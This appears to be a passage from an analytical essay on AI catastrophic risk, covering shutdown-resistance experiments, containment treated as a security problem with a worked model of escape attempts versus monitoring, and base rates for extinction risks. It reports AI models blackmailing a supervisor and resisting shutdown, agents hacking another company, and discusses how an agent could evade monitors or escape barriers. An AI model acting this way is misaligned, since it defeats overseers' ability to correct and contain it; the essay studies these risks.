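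The assumption of equal likelihood is hard to defend. Thorstad pointed out that, under this assumption, a machine that had learned not to steal garden snakes would be no less likely to steal an albino snake if it had never met one. Current systems learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and usually apply them to new cases, though they sometimes fail to. The theorem assumes that a machine has learned nothing about situations it has not met.

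Thornley has also worked on a remedy, which shows what it might take to counteract one of Omohundro's drives. It involves training agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, so that they have no reason to prolong their own operation. In work that Thorstad describes, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button delays the end of the game. They measured neutrality as −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible length of game. With two possible lengths, it is highest, at 1, when the agent is equally likely to choose either.

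The agents came close to the maximum and collected nearly as many coins as they could have in games of the lengths they chose. But Thorstad objected to judging them this way. In his example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button, and an ordinary agent presses it to reach a second coin. A neutral agent presses it only about half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. Designers can counteract the drive on a small grid, but the agent then passes up useful work.

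### Tests on current models

By 2025, researchers could test the argument on real systems. Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models described an experiment in which a model had access to fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Nobody had told it to protect itself in this way, so the result is an example of an unintended instrumental goal, though in a situation the researchers had made up.

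The most comprehensive study that Thorstad found was by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen leading models a series of mathematics problems. The models had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, they learned that running the command again would start a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered further problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

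Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when they told it to comply even if this interrupted its task, and fell to 2% only when they told it that the instruction took priority over all others. Schlatter and colleagues concluded that resistance can arise in some leading systems and may be difficult to remove.

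Thorstad accepted that some systems resist shutdown in some situations, but he thought the study provided little evidence of catastrophic risk. He argued that it was a single study of one task that involved no significant harm, and that one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance. That last point holds only for the tests with added instructions. Without those instructions, the three most capable models resisted about nine times in ten.

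The two sides also disagree about why the models resisted. Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the work on three leading models with stronger shutdown requests. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared when the researchers told the models that the way to shut themselves down was to keep asking for the next problem. It also disappeared when the researchers said they would wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system. If the models had been protecting their own existence, this should have made them resist more. They seem instead to have been finishing the task because they thought the user wanted them to.

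This is evidence against a survival instinct, but Omohundro's argument does not depend on one. His chess robot resists being turned off so that it can keep playing chess, and a model that avoids shutdown to finish its mathematics does so for the same kind of reason. Unlike the robot, most of the models were willing to stop when people made clear that they wanted them to. The results therefore support both the claim that pursuing a task can lead a machine to avoid shutdown and Thorstad's reply that other goals can override this tendency.

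The 2010 warning about imitation makes good behaviour harder to interpret. If an unsafe machine would comply while it was weak, then compliance by today's models can't rule out resistance by stronger ones. Taken too far, this reasoning would make the theory impossible to test by observing how machines behave. Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped to avoid this problem by looking inside the machine. An engineer who inspected Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, might not be able to predict that it would win, but could see that it was searching for winning positions. However, programmers wrote that search by hand, whereas the models in the shutdown tests acquired most of their behaviour through training, and nobody can read their goals from the code in the same way.

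## Why containment may work less well against an agent

Engineers who can't read a machine's goals can still try to contain it by putting physical, technical or procedural barriers between it and the outside world, as laboratories do with germs and power companies do with radioactive fuel. The writers who set AI apart from other hazards expected barriers to work much less well against a superintelligence, because it would have a reason to get out and could search for a way. In effect, they were applying the distinction engineers already made between safety and security.

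### Accidents and attackers

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) summarises the usual definitions, in which safety is protection from unintentional harm and security is protection from intentional harm. A safety engineer worries that a valve might stick, while a security engineer worries that somebody will find out how to make it stick and do so while the alarm is out of order.

According to *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019), safety engineers assume that accidents result from random, unintentional failures and that the operator means well, while security engineers assume intelligent attackers whose methods change fast. Safety engineers also generally share what they know about a fault, because this helps everyone who owns the same equipment. Security engineers may keep it to themselves, because a report about a faulty lock, for example, helps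 burglars as well as owners.

The computer security expert Bruce Schneier, in his *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, distinguished programming Murphy's computer, which suffers random errors, from programming "Satan's computer", where an intelligent adversary tries to make things fail in the worst way at the worst time. A system can fail against such an adversary even if its builders followed the best practice of the day. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) explains that this is because any engineering guarantee depends on certain conditions. A bridge will stand if the traffic on it weighs less than a certain limit. Drivers aren't trying to find that limit, but attackers look for the conditions a designer took for granted and break them.

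Yudkowsky gave an extreme example in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). A program has 10^2400 possible inputs, and 10^100 of them make it do something its designer did not intend. If a billion inputs arrive every second and nobody has chosen them to cause trouble, the program won't receive a bad one before the end of the universe. But an attacker who understands the program may be able to work out what a bad input looks like and send one on the first day.

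The early claim about AI was that an intelligent machine would turn its containment from a safety problem into a security problem. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), which proposes separate Chinese terms for the two, defines safety as keeping a system from harming its surroundings, and security as keeping threats in the surroundings from harming the system. By that definition, an AI that escapes and hurts people is a safety failure. But the usual safety methods, such as listing how each part might break, do not account for something trying to break the parts. If the AI is an agent with a reason to leave, its keepers need security methods, such as paying testers to attack the barriers, and must apply them to a threat inside the system.

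### How repeated attempts change the odds

Suppose, for illustration, that three barriers surround a hazard, that each fails 1 time in 100, and that their failures are independent. A single chance event then has a 1 in a million chance of getting through all three (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100).

Now suppose the hazard is a machine that can make 100,000 independent attempts to get past the same barriers, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success. The probability that every attempt fails is (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 0.905, so the machine has about a 9.5% chance of getting out.

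But the machine's keepers may notice its attempts. If they catch 10% of failed attempts and stop the machine the first time they catch one, it makes only about ten attempts on average, and its chance of getting out falls to about 1 in 100,000. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, and people catch a failed one with probability c, the machine eventually gets out with probability p / (p + c − pc). When p is much smaller than c, this is close to p/c. The table gives the results for a machine that can make up to 100,000 attempts.

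| Share of failed attempts that people catch | Chance that the machine gets out |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.001% |

With good monitoring, the number of attempts a machine could make hardly matters. If people catch 1 failed attempt in 10, a machine that could make a million attempts would do no better than one that could make 100,000, because people would almost always catch it long before its 100,000th attempt.

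This reassuring result holds only if the developers shut the machine down for good after catching an attempt. If they switch it back on each time, and it eventually makes all 100,000 attempts, its chance goes back to 9.5%. A company that has spent heavily on a machine may well prefer to repair the barrier and carry on.

The calculation also assumes that the machine has to get through all three barriers in a single attempt. If it can get past one barrier, stay there and start work on the next, it needs about 300 attempts on average instead of a million. Even if people catch 10% of its failures, it now gets out about 1 time in 1,300.

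The calculation also assumes that every attempt has a new, independent chance of success, which can overstate the risk. That assumption may be reasonable for a tired guard, but it is often wrong for software, because a program either has a flaw or it doesn't. If "1 in 100" is the chance that a barrier contains any flaw the machine could find, and flaws in different barriers are independent, then the chance that all three barriers have one is 1 in a million, no matter how many times the machine tries.

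The same three barriers can be nearly worthless or nearly perfect, depending on what the engineers mean by a failure rate and how well they monitor the machine. An agent also makes the rates less reliable. A machine that understood its barriers would choose the attempts most likely to work, and if it also understood the monitoring, it would avoid attempts that people were likely to catch. If people caught 10% of clumsy attempts in tests, they would catch a smaller share of careful ones.

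### The claim from Vinge to Chalmers

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He was answering Drexler, who thought people could confine superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers and safely examine and use their results. Vinge asked readers to imagine living under house arrest, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. A week for the masters would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years, as the prisoner experiences them, the prisoner could think of "helpful advice" that would also happen to set them free.

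The thought experiment requires only a fast mind, so it is less speculative than arguments about minds of a wholly different quality. But speed gives the prisoner more time to think, not more attempts. The prisoner still has to wait for the slow masters to read each message and react, and can learn about them only at that pace. Vinge also assumed that some piece of advice would work. Masters who never acted on advice they couldn't check would be much harder to fool, but they would get less use out of their prisoner.

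He objected to built-in rules for a different reason. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machine. That claim is about the people who build AI. It applies just as well to strict containment, and it could be true even if the barriers were perfect.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI might escape containment by persuading its keepers to let it out. His standard reply to people who proposed keeping an AI in isolation was that humans "are not secure systems". In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he recounted playing the AI in five role-played confinement games and talking his way out in three. He kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge why he won or whether the result would carry over to a real machine and trained keepers.

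In his chapter on global risk, Yudkowsky turned the point into a rule for designers. They should assume that the machine will have absolute power, and if it would hurt people in that case, the design is wrong. Engineers often plan for a heavier load than they expect, and designers can likewise follow this rule without proving that containment would fail. The rule is sensible advice for someone designing a machine's goals, but it is not an estimate of how likely a real machine is to escape.

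The philosopher David Chalmers was initially more confident in barriers. In a talk reported in *the leakproof singularity* (2009), he suggested evolving AI inside a simulated world that people would create and monitor. He thought this was both the most plausible and the safest route to superintelligence. The designers would allow "no red pills", a reference to the film *The Matrix*, in which people take a red pill to leave a simulated world.

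By 2010 Chalmers had concluded that a leakproof world was impossible, or at least pointless. People would have to observe the machine to use it, and whatever they observed would affect them. To have any hope of containing it, they would also have to keep information from getting in, which would mean no conversation, no human texts and as few signs as possible that anyone had designed its world. Chalmers thought that a superintelligence in communication with people would get out if it wanted to, because it could work out what to tell them.

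He still recommended virtual worlds for early systems. He expected people to have at least some time to study the systems there without giving them control over anything outside, and he thought this almost certainly safer than giving them bodies. On his view, containment could give people time with weaker machines but would fail against a superintelligence. Developers have since ignored his conditions about information by training their models on enormous amounts of human writing and letting the public talk to them.

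Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, treated loss of control as the risk that is "novel to AI as technology". They thought that arms races and weapons made with AI had more in common with older dangers such as nuclear weapons. They doubted that people could control a more capable system, partly because people might not be able to predict what it would do. Their example was AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, partly with moves that neither its engineers nor expert players had foreseen. The example also shows a limit of the argument, because even AlphaGo's unexpected moves had to be on the board. Unpredictable behaviour threatens containment only if some of the actions available to the system can have effects outside the limits set for it.

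### Failures without an opponent

Containment often fails even when nobody is trying to defeat it. In 1978 a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, who worked in the same building as a laboratory studying smallpox, caught the disease and died. In 2004 researchers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS at work, and the infection spread to people outside, one of whom died. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus from a research site at Pirbright in England reached cattle on nearby farms, and investigators thought leaking drains were the most likely route.

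Repetition alone can produce such escapes. If a laboratory has a 1 in a million chance of an escape on any day, then about 270 laboratories working for a year will together have a 9.5% chance of at least one, the same as the machine has over 100,000 attempts. The formula is the same whether the attempts are planned or result from carelessness, so the number of attempts can't be what makes AI different in kind.

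Several barriers can also fail together without an attacker. In 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. If a shared cause disables all three barriers in the invented example 1 time in 1,000, the chance of an escape rises from 1 in a million to about 1 in 1,000. Safety engineers knew about this problem well before anyone proposed containing a superintelligence.

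Repairs after a containment failure may be less effective against an AI agent than against a virus. Mending a leaking drain makes the virus less likely to escape again, but an agent may respond to a repair by trying to escape somewhere else.

That difference isn't unique to AI either, because people who use germs as weapons are agents too. In 2008 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended that the Department of Homeland Security model terrorists as intelligent adversaries in its assessments of bioterrorism. Terrorists who hear about a new vaccine may choose a different disease. Assessors who treat the choice of germ as a matter of chance would count the vaccine as removing all the risk from the disease it prevents, without allowing for that switch. The committee also described exercises in which one team plays the terrorists and tries to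 win.

Biology can pose a security problem as well as a safety problem, although a germ, unlike a misaligned AI, is not itself the attacker. The comparison doesn't apply to some physics experiments, because physicists have no barrier that could contain a collapse of the vacuum. They rely instead on an argument that their experiments won't cause one.

### What people control

Machines also have weaknesses that germs lack. A virus can use any susceptible body it reaches, of which there are billions, but a large AI model needs specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and people to maintain both. An early reply to Vinge, in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, similarly argued that failures of power and support would interrupt the progress of any small group that raced ahead of the rest of humanity, because nothing works perfectly. The reply added that the group would still have to protect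 its physical needs from angry people.

Developers can also record everything a machine sends and receives, pause it, slow it down, and run a copy many times in a harmless setting to see what it does. By contrast, an infected person may pass on a disease for days before anybody knows, and nobody can replay the infection to find out how it spread. In the invented example, better monitoring cut the chance of escape by a factor of nearly 10,000, far more than a stronger wall would probably achieve.

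These advantages have limits. A machine that copied itself to computers elsewhere would no longer depend on the people who first switched it on, although a large model could run only where somebody had enough hardware. Records help only if a person or program can recognise an escape attempt in them. People who can cut off the power may not want to, because they rely on the machine's work.

Usefulness causes a similar problem for the barriers. A laboratory can study a virus for years without letting it out. An AI company's customers want its models to write to other computers, send messages and spend money, so the company has to make openings in the barriers deliberately and then try to control what goes through them. Vold and Harris, who considered existential risk very low, thought the case for it depended on an advanced system's goals and on how far the system could change the world directly.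 Developers decide much of the latter when they choose what a system may access.

### Two findings from 2026

According to OpenAI, agents it was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI says it identified them as the likely attackers about a week after the attack ended. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs.

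Neither finding involved a superintelligence, so Chalmers was probably too optimistic about how well people would contain early systems. The breach is stronger evidence that agents can get past barriers than that they will try to, since hacking was what the test measured. It also shows that real monitoring can be much weaker than in the invented example, where the keepers stop the machine as soon as they catch it.

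The British figures suggest that an agent that had overstepped once was more likely to do so again. If the 19 unsanctioned actions had fallen at random among the 122 runs, they would have turned up in about 18 different runs, but they turned up in only 10. Another possible explanation is that testers counted several steps of one plan as separate actions. A monitor that ended each run at the first unsanctioned action would have prevented nine of the 19, but not the first one in each of the 10 runs.

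## The missing base rate for AI catastrophe

Ideally, people would estimate the likelihood of an AI catastrophe from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a relevant record, as insurers do by counting house fires. British testers could count unsanctioned actions in test runs, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count. In his 2006 draft, Yudkowsky argued that an AI catastrophe was "more worrisome, not less" because it had neither a record, as asteroids do, nor a confirmed theory, as physics disasters do.

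Bostrom made a related point in 2002. Humanity had survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so he argued that they seemed unlikely to wipe it out in the next century or two. He did not find the same reassurance about the products of advanced civilisation, because they are too new to have a long record.

### What a record of survival can show

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) quantified Bostrom's point about nature in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They had no human extinctions to count, so they asked how high the yearly risk could have been without making humanity's survival very unlikely.

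If the risk of extinction is m every year, the chance of surviving T years is (1 − m)^T, which is very close to e^(−mT) when m is small. Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If m were 1 in 87,000, humanity would have had about a 10% chance of surviving 200,000 years. If m were 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been less than one in a million.

Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues concluded that the yearly risk from all natural causes together is likely to be below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowered the first limit to 1 in 870,000. Unlike adding up the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and so on, this method also covers natural hazards that nobody has thought of.

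The 10% is the chance of surviving this long if the yearly extinction risk were 1 in 87,000. It isn't the chance that the risk is that high, which also depends on other evidence. Some of that evidence is consistent with the limits. One of the higher estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million years of a species' existence, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance each year, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years.

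The limits hold only for hazards that have stayed the same or become less dangerous. Modern travel, for example, could spread a natural disease much further than before. But for such a disease to have a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of causing extinction, modern conditions would have to make it at least 14 times as dangerous as even the looser limit allows.

### Whether survivors get a biased record

Nobody can look back and find that their own species died out. Bostrom warned in 2002 that people should therefore be careful about inferring from humanity's survival that it is resilient. Even if life dies out early on most planets like Earth, anyone able to think about the question will be on a planet where life survived. He called this an observation selection effect.

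Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, illustrated the effect with a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in some period and that people have a 10% chance of surviving. Out of 1,000 inhabited planets, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on only 50 of those. With the 500 planets that had no eruption, that leaves 550 inhabited planets. About 9% of them would have an eruption in their past, so people who used that figure would underestimate the true chance by a factor of 5.5. Ćirković and his colleagues thought that estimates from history deserved no confidence for events that nobody could survive.

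In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Thomas (2024) replied that long survival is evidence that deadly events are rare. To adapt the example, suppose people know that their planet has had one eruption in ten such periods. If the chance of an eruption were 50% in each period, the probability of that history, including their survival, would be 10 × 0.5 × 0.5^9 × 0.1, or about 0.1%. If the chance were 10%, the probability would be 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9 × 0.1, or about 3.9%. Their history therefore favours 10%, the frequency they observed, over 50% by about 40 to 1. The 10% chance of surviving an eruption appears in both calculations, so it does not affect the comparison.

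The two sides disagree about whether people may treat their own existence as evidence or should take it for granted because they could not have observed anything else. Thomas's view that it can be evidence seems more natural. Someone who has survived a hundred games of Russian roulette has good reason to suspect that the gun wasn't loaded, even though they couldn't have reached any conclusion if they had died.

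For natural extinction, it may not matter much that only a surviving species can make the estimate. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues repeated their calculation to account for this. If a single chance step had turned early humans into people who could study their own past, the limit rose from 1 in 87,000 to no more than about 1 in 53,000. Humanity's survival record became useless as evidence only if that development had to take almost exactly as long as it did. They found this implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

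### Bounds on physics disasters

Physicists can't wait 200,000 years to see whether an accelerator is safe. When people worried about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, the laboratory's reviewers looked for natural processes that had already created similar conditions. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, 2000) covers three possible disasters: a black hole, a collapse of the vacuum, and a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. Frank Wilczek, one of the reviewers, later wrote the chapter on physics disasters in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book.

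Cosmic rays are fast particles from space that often collide with other matter. The reviewers cited an earlier calculation that about 10^47 collisions comparable to RHIC's had already happened close enough for their effects to have reached Earth. RHIC would add about 2 × 10^11. Because the natural collisions had not destroyed the vacuum, the chance that RHIC would do so was at most about 2 × 10^11 / 10^47, or 2 × 10^−36. The reviewers made a similar argument about strangelets, based on the Moon's survival after about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei on its surface.

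The argument about the Moon has a gap, because a strangelet from a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might break up before it did any harm, while one from an accelerator could be nearly at rest. Jaffe and his colleagues accepted that sufficiently unlikely assumptions could defeat the argument, but they considered the argument less important than the theoretical reasons for thinking that RHIC could not make a dangerous strangelet at all. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) criticised the bounds from observation but agreed that their flaws did not affect the theoretical arguments.

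Survivorship is a bigger problem for the argument about vacuum collapse. A collapse would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see one coming or find the remains of an earlier one. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, tried to get round this using the date of Earth's formation, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If collapses were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than Earth. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that natural catastrophes sterilise a planet like Earth at most about once in a billion years. They also assumed that nature triggers such events at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, which gave a yearly risk from accelerators of at most 1 in 10^12.

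In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, a reply to the shorter version of their paper in *Nature*, Kent objected that the date of Earth's formation is not evidence about most of these catastrophes. A black hole that passed through this part of space before the solar system formed would not have stopped Earth from forming later. The longer version of the paper, which credits Kent with spotting loopholes, uses the date only for vacuum collapse and relies on the survival of planets and old stars for the other disasters.

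Kent also doubted that 1 in 10^12 was "reassuringly small". On the most cautious assumptions, the factor of 1,000 fell to 10, and an accident would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations from existing. His paper *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argued that, given the potential loss, the risk bounds for RHIC were not small by the usual standards for public safety.

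### When the safety argument may be wrong

All these figures assume that somebody's reasoning is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this assumption can matter. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. In one example, a report puts this chance at one in a billion, but readers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, making the total about 1,000 times the report's figure.

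Making the report's figure smaller would hardly lower the overall risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 for a black hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the accelerator near Geneva. Given the same two doubts, the overall risk would still be about one in a million even with a figure that low.

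Experts do make serious mistakes about well-understood physics. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected the Castle Bravo test to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT, but it released 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. Ord and his colleagues also pointed out that RHIC ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that its safety case ignored observer selection. If Thomas is right that this omission was not a flaw, then Tegmark and Bostrom were wrong to think it needed correcting, so experts made a mistake either way.

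The weak part of the method is P(X|not A), the probability of a disaster if the argument fails, because few people have any idea what it is. Independent arguments can reduce the need to guess. A 2008 study of the LHC by Giddings and Mangano gave three. Any black holes the LHC made should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep their electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside Earth long ago. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to be wrong for the LHC to be dangerous. Ord and his colleagues thought this made the safety case much stronger but still wanted more work on the chance of an error.

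Yudkowsky was right that physicists had a precisely confirmed model and AI researchers did not. He wrote that such a model could place "infinitesimal upper bounds" on the probability of a disaster, but once people allow for mistakes, the bounds are small rather than infinitesimal.

### Nuclear war, engineered germs and AI

Neither kind of bound covers most man-made hazards. Tegmark and Bostrom excluded disasters that become possible only with new technology, including nuclear annihilation and extinction by engineered microbes. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues made a similar exception. Their formula can still be applied to a shorter record, but it then rules out little.

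The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, so rival states have had nuclear weapons for 77 years without fighting a nuclear war. That record would have had a 10% chance if m were 2.3/77, or about 3% a year. The table uses the same 10% level for each event.

| Event | Years without it | Highest yearly risk at the 10% level |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from natural causes | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
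| Nuclear war between rival states | 77 | 1 in 33 |
| Pandemic from a virus that people built from scratch | 24 | 1 in 10 |
| Catastrophe caused by a superintelligence | 0 | No limit |

The figure for nuclear war is a very weak bound. If the risk were 3% every year, there would be about a 95% chance of a war within a century. The figure also covers war rather than extinction. To estimate the risk of extinction, people would have to multiply it by the chance that a war would kill everyone, and there is no record on which to base that second number. Bostrom noted that the effects of a large war on the climate were not well known.

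Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues used the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to show how high the risk of extinction from nuclear war could be. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the crisis at between one in three and even. If a nuclear war had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, his lower figure implies a risk of 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times their upper limit of 1 in 14,000 a year for natural causes. Both inputs are guesses, but their product would have to be more than four times too high for the actual risk to fall below that limit.

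The figure for engineered viruses depends heavily on when the count begins. The table starts in 2002, when researchers reported building a working poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. Starting with the first genetic engineering in the early 1970s would lower the bound to about 4% a year. Neither start date justifies assuming a constant risk, because the tools have kept getting cheaper and more powerful. Records of natural pandemics and laboratory escapes can help assessors estimate how often germs get out and how fast they spread, but not how deadly a designed germ would be.

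For superintelligence, T is zero, so e^(−mT) is 1 whatever the value of m. There is no track record to favor one level of risk over another. The same is true of Bostrom's destructive nanobots, which nobody has built. The missing base rate therefore distinguishes AI from asteroids and particle accelerators, but engineered germs share much of the problem and nuclear war shares some of it.

### Whether a missing bound is a reason to worry

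A missing record can make one hazard look worse than another. Suppose somebody thinks, for each of two hazards, that there is a 90% chance that the risk of disaster this century is one in a million and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10. The overall risk of each is then about 1%. If a long record rules out the higher figure for the first hazard, its risk falls to one in a million. The second hazard has no record, so its risk stays at about 1%.

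But nothing has made the second hazard more dangerous. If the same person had first given the higher figure a 0.1% chance, they would have put the risk of the second hazard at about 1 in 10,000 instead. The lack of a record doesn't show which starting point is right. Yudkowsky's inference is therefore reasonable as a comparison with a hazard shown to be rare, but it doesn't show that an AI catastrophe is likely.

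A missing track record isn't enough to make a technology alarming, since the first telephone had none either. Ord and his colleagues faced a similar objection to their own argument, that it would forbid people to drop a pencil because nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They replied that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to do so, and that holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous. For AI, the arguments about goals and containment are meant to show how a catastrophe could plausibly happen, and the missing base rate adds to the case for concern only if those arguments have some force.

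The formula for flawed arguments can raise or lower the estimate of AI risk. Doubt about an argument raises a very low estimate, because almost any alternative is higher, but Ord and his colleagues noted that it lowers a very high one. Suppose an argument puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the risk is 10%. The overall risk is then 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 81%. People who are almost certain that AI will be safe, or that it will kill everyone, should therefore move towards the middle unless they have an unusually reliable argument.

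### Choosing a reference class

The economist Robin Hanson thought history could still help. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, he recommended taking an "outside view", which means finding similar past cases and expecting the new one to turn out much like them. Forecasters who reason only from the details of the case at hand tend to be overconfident.

Hanson's reference class for advanced AI was the earlier great changes in economic growth. He estimated that human population or output had doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth became more than 200 times as fast with farming and about 60 times as fast again with industry. Another change on that scale would be enormous, but Hanson doubted that a single small AI project would suddenly take over the world, because innovations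 had usually spread and built on one another.

Yudkowsky replied that the outside view works when new cases come from the same process as the old ones. For example, students can estimate when they will finish an essay by looking at when they finished earlier ones. He did not think that a machine able to improve its own intelligence would come from the same process as farms and factories. Hanson's reference class also contains only two or three changes.

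Other reference classes would give very different answers. One is new technologies, which number in the thousands and have caused no human extinctions. Another is predictions that a technology would end the world, all of which have failed so far. A third includes cases in which a more capable species moved into the territory of its less capable relatives. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues noted that our own lineage probably drove some other human species to extinction. People who see AI as a tool will tend to choose the class of new technologies, while those who see it as an agent will tend to choose the class of competing species. A reference class can't settle their disagreement because they have to decide whether AI is a tool or an agent before choosing one.

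Hanson's method is still useful. Anyone who claims that AI is an exception to a long history has to explain how AI differs and why that difference should change the outcome.

### Estimates without a record

In 2025 and 2026, estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe still depended mainly on judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this differs from ordinary risk management only in degree. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers warned against the launch without evidence from large statistical trials. Decisions about risk often involve imprecise and disputed expert judgements, and waiting for better figures is itself a decision.

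To collect such judgements, Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They asked some how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others how likely AI was to cause the same outcome because people could not control it, and the median answer was 10%. The second outcome is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, but the result suggests that the wording partly affected their answers.

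Another way to estimate the risk is to break it into steps. In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He multiplied six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened: 65% that advanced AI agents become feasible, 80% that people have strong incentives to build them, 40% that safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones, 65% that some seek power in damaging ways, 40% that this leaves humanity permanently powerless, and 95% that such an outcome is an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5%.

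This shows readers exactly where they disagree, but small changes to the estimates can add up. Raising both 40% figures to 60% would more than double the total, to about 12%. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10%. The steps can also leave out ways for people to recover, or other routes to the same disaster. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of places where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond in time.

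Developers can also make a safety argument about a particular model. In 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work, and judged the risk to be very low but not negligible. Such arguments resemble the safety reports on accelerators, and the formula for flawed arguments also applies to them. They can draw on tests of a model's behavior, but they have no equivalent of the Moon, which had survived billions of years of similar collisions. They also cover only the models and uses examined, so a more capable model needs a new argument.

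Counts of smaller incidents might provide some of the missing record. Ord and his colleagues suggested checking a theory of rare disasters against the smaller, more common ones it predicts. This works well for asteroids because small ones hit Earth much more often than large ones, and astronomers can count both with telescopes to estimate how much rarer the large ones are without waiting for a catastrophe.

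The AI incidents of 2026 are harder to scale up in this way. A small impact releases a small part of the energy of a large one, but an agent that broke into another company's systems did not do a small part of what a superintelligence would need to do to defeat humanity. The number of incidents also depends on how many tests people run, what they ask the agents to do and what they call an incident. Testers who ran twice as many difficult tests would probably find more incidents, even with the same agents.

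Counts are more useful for testing the theory behind the estimates. If more capable agents are more likely to work around barriers, successive models given the same tasks and barriers should work around them more often. A clear rise would support that part of the argument, although it would not give the probability of a catastrophe. A fall would be harder to interpret, because the newer models might have learned to recognise the tests.

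## One failure that cannot be corrected

Bostrom pointed out that nobody can learn to handle an existential risk by trial and error, and this applies to asteroids and nuclear war as much as to AI. He concluded that people would have to foresee new kinds of threat and bear the cost of prevention before any disaster had shown that the threats were real.

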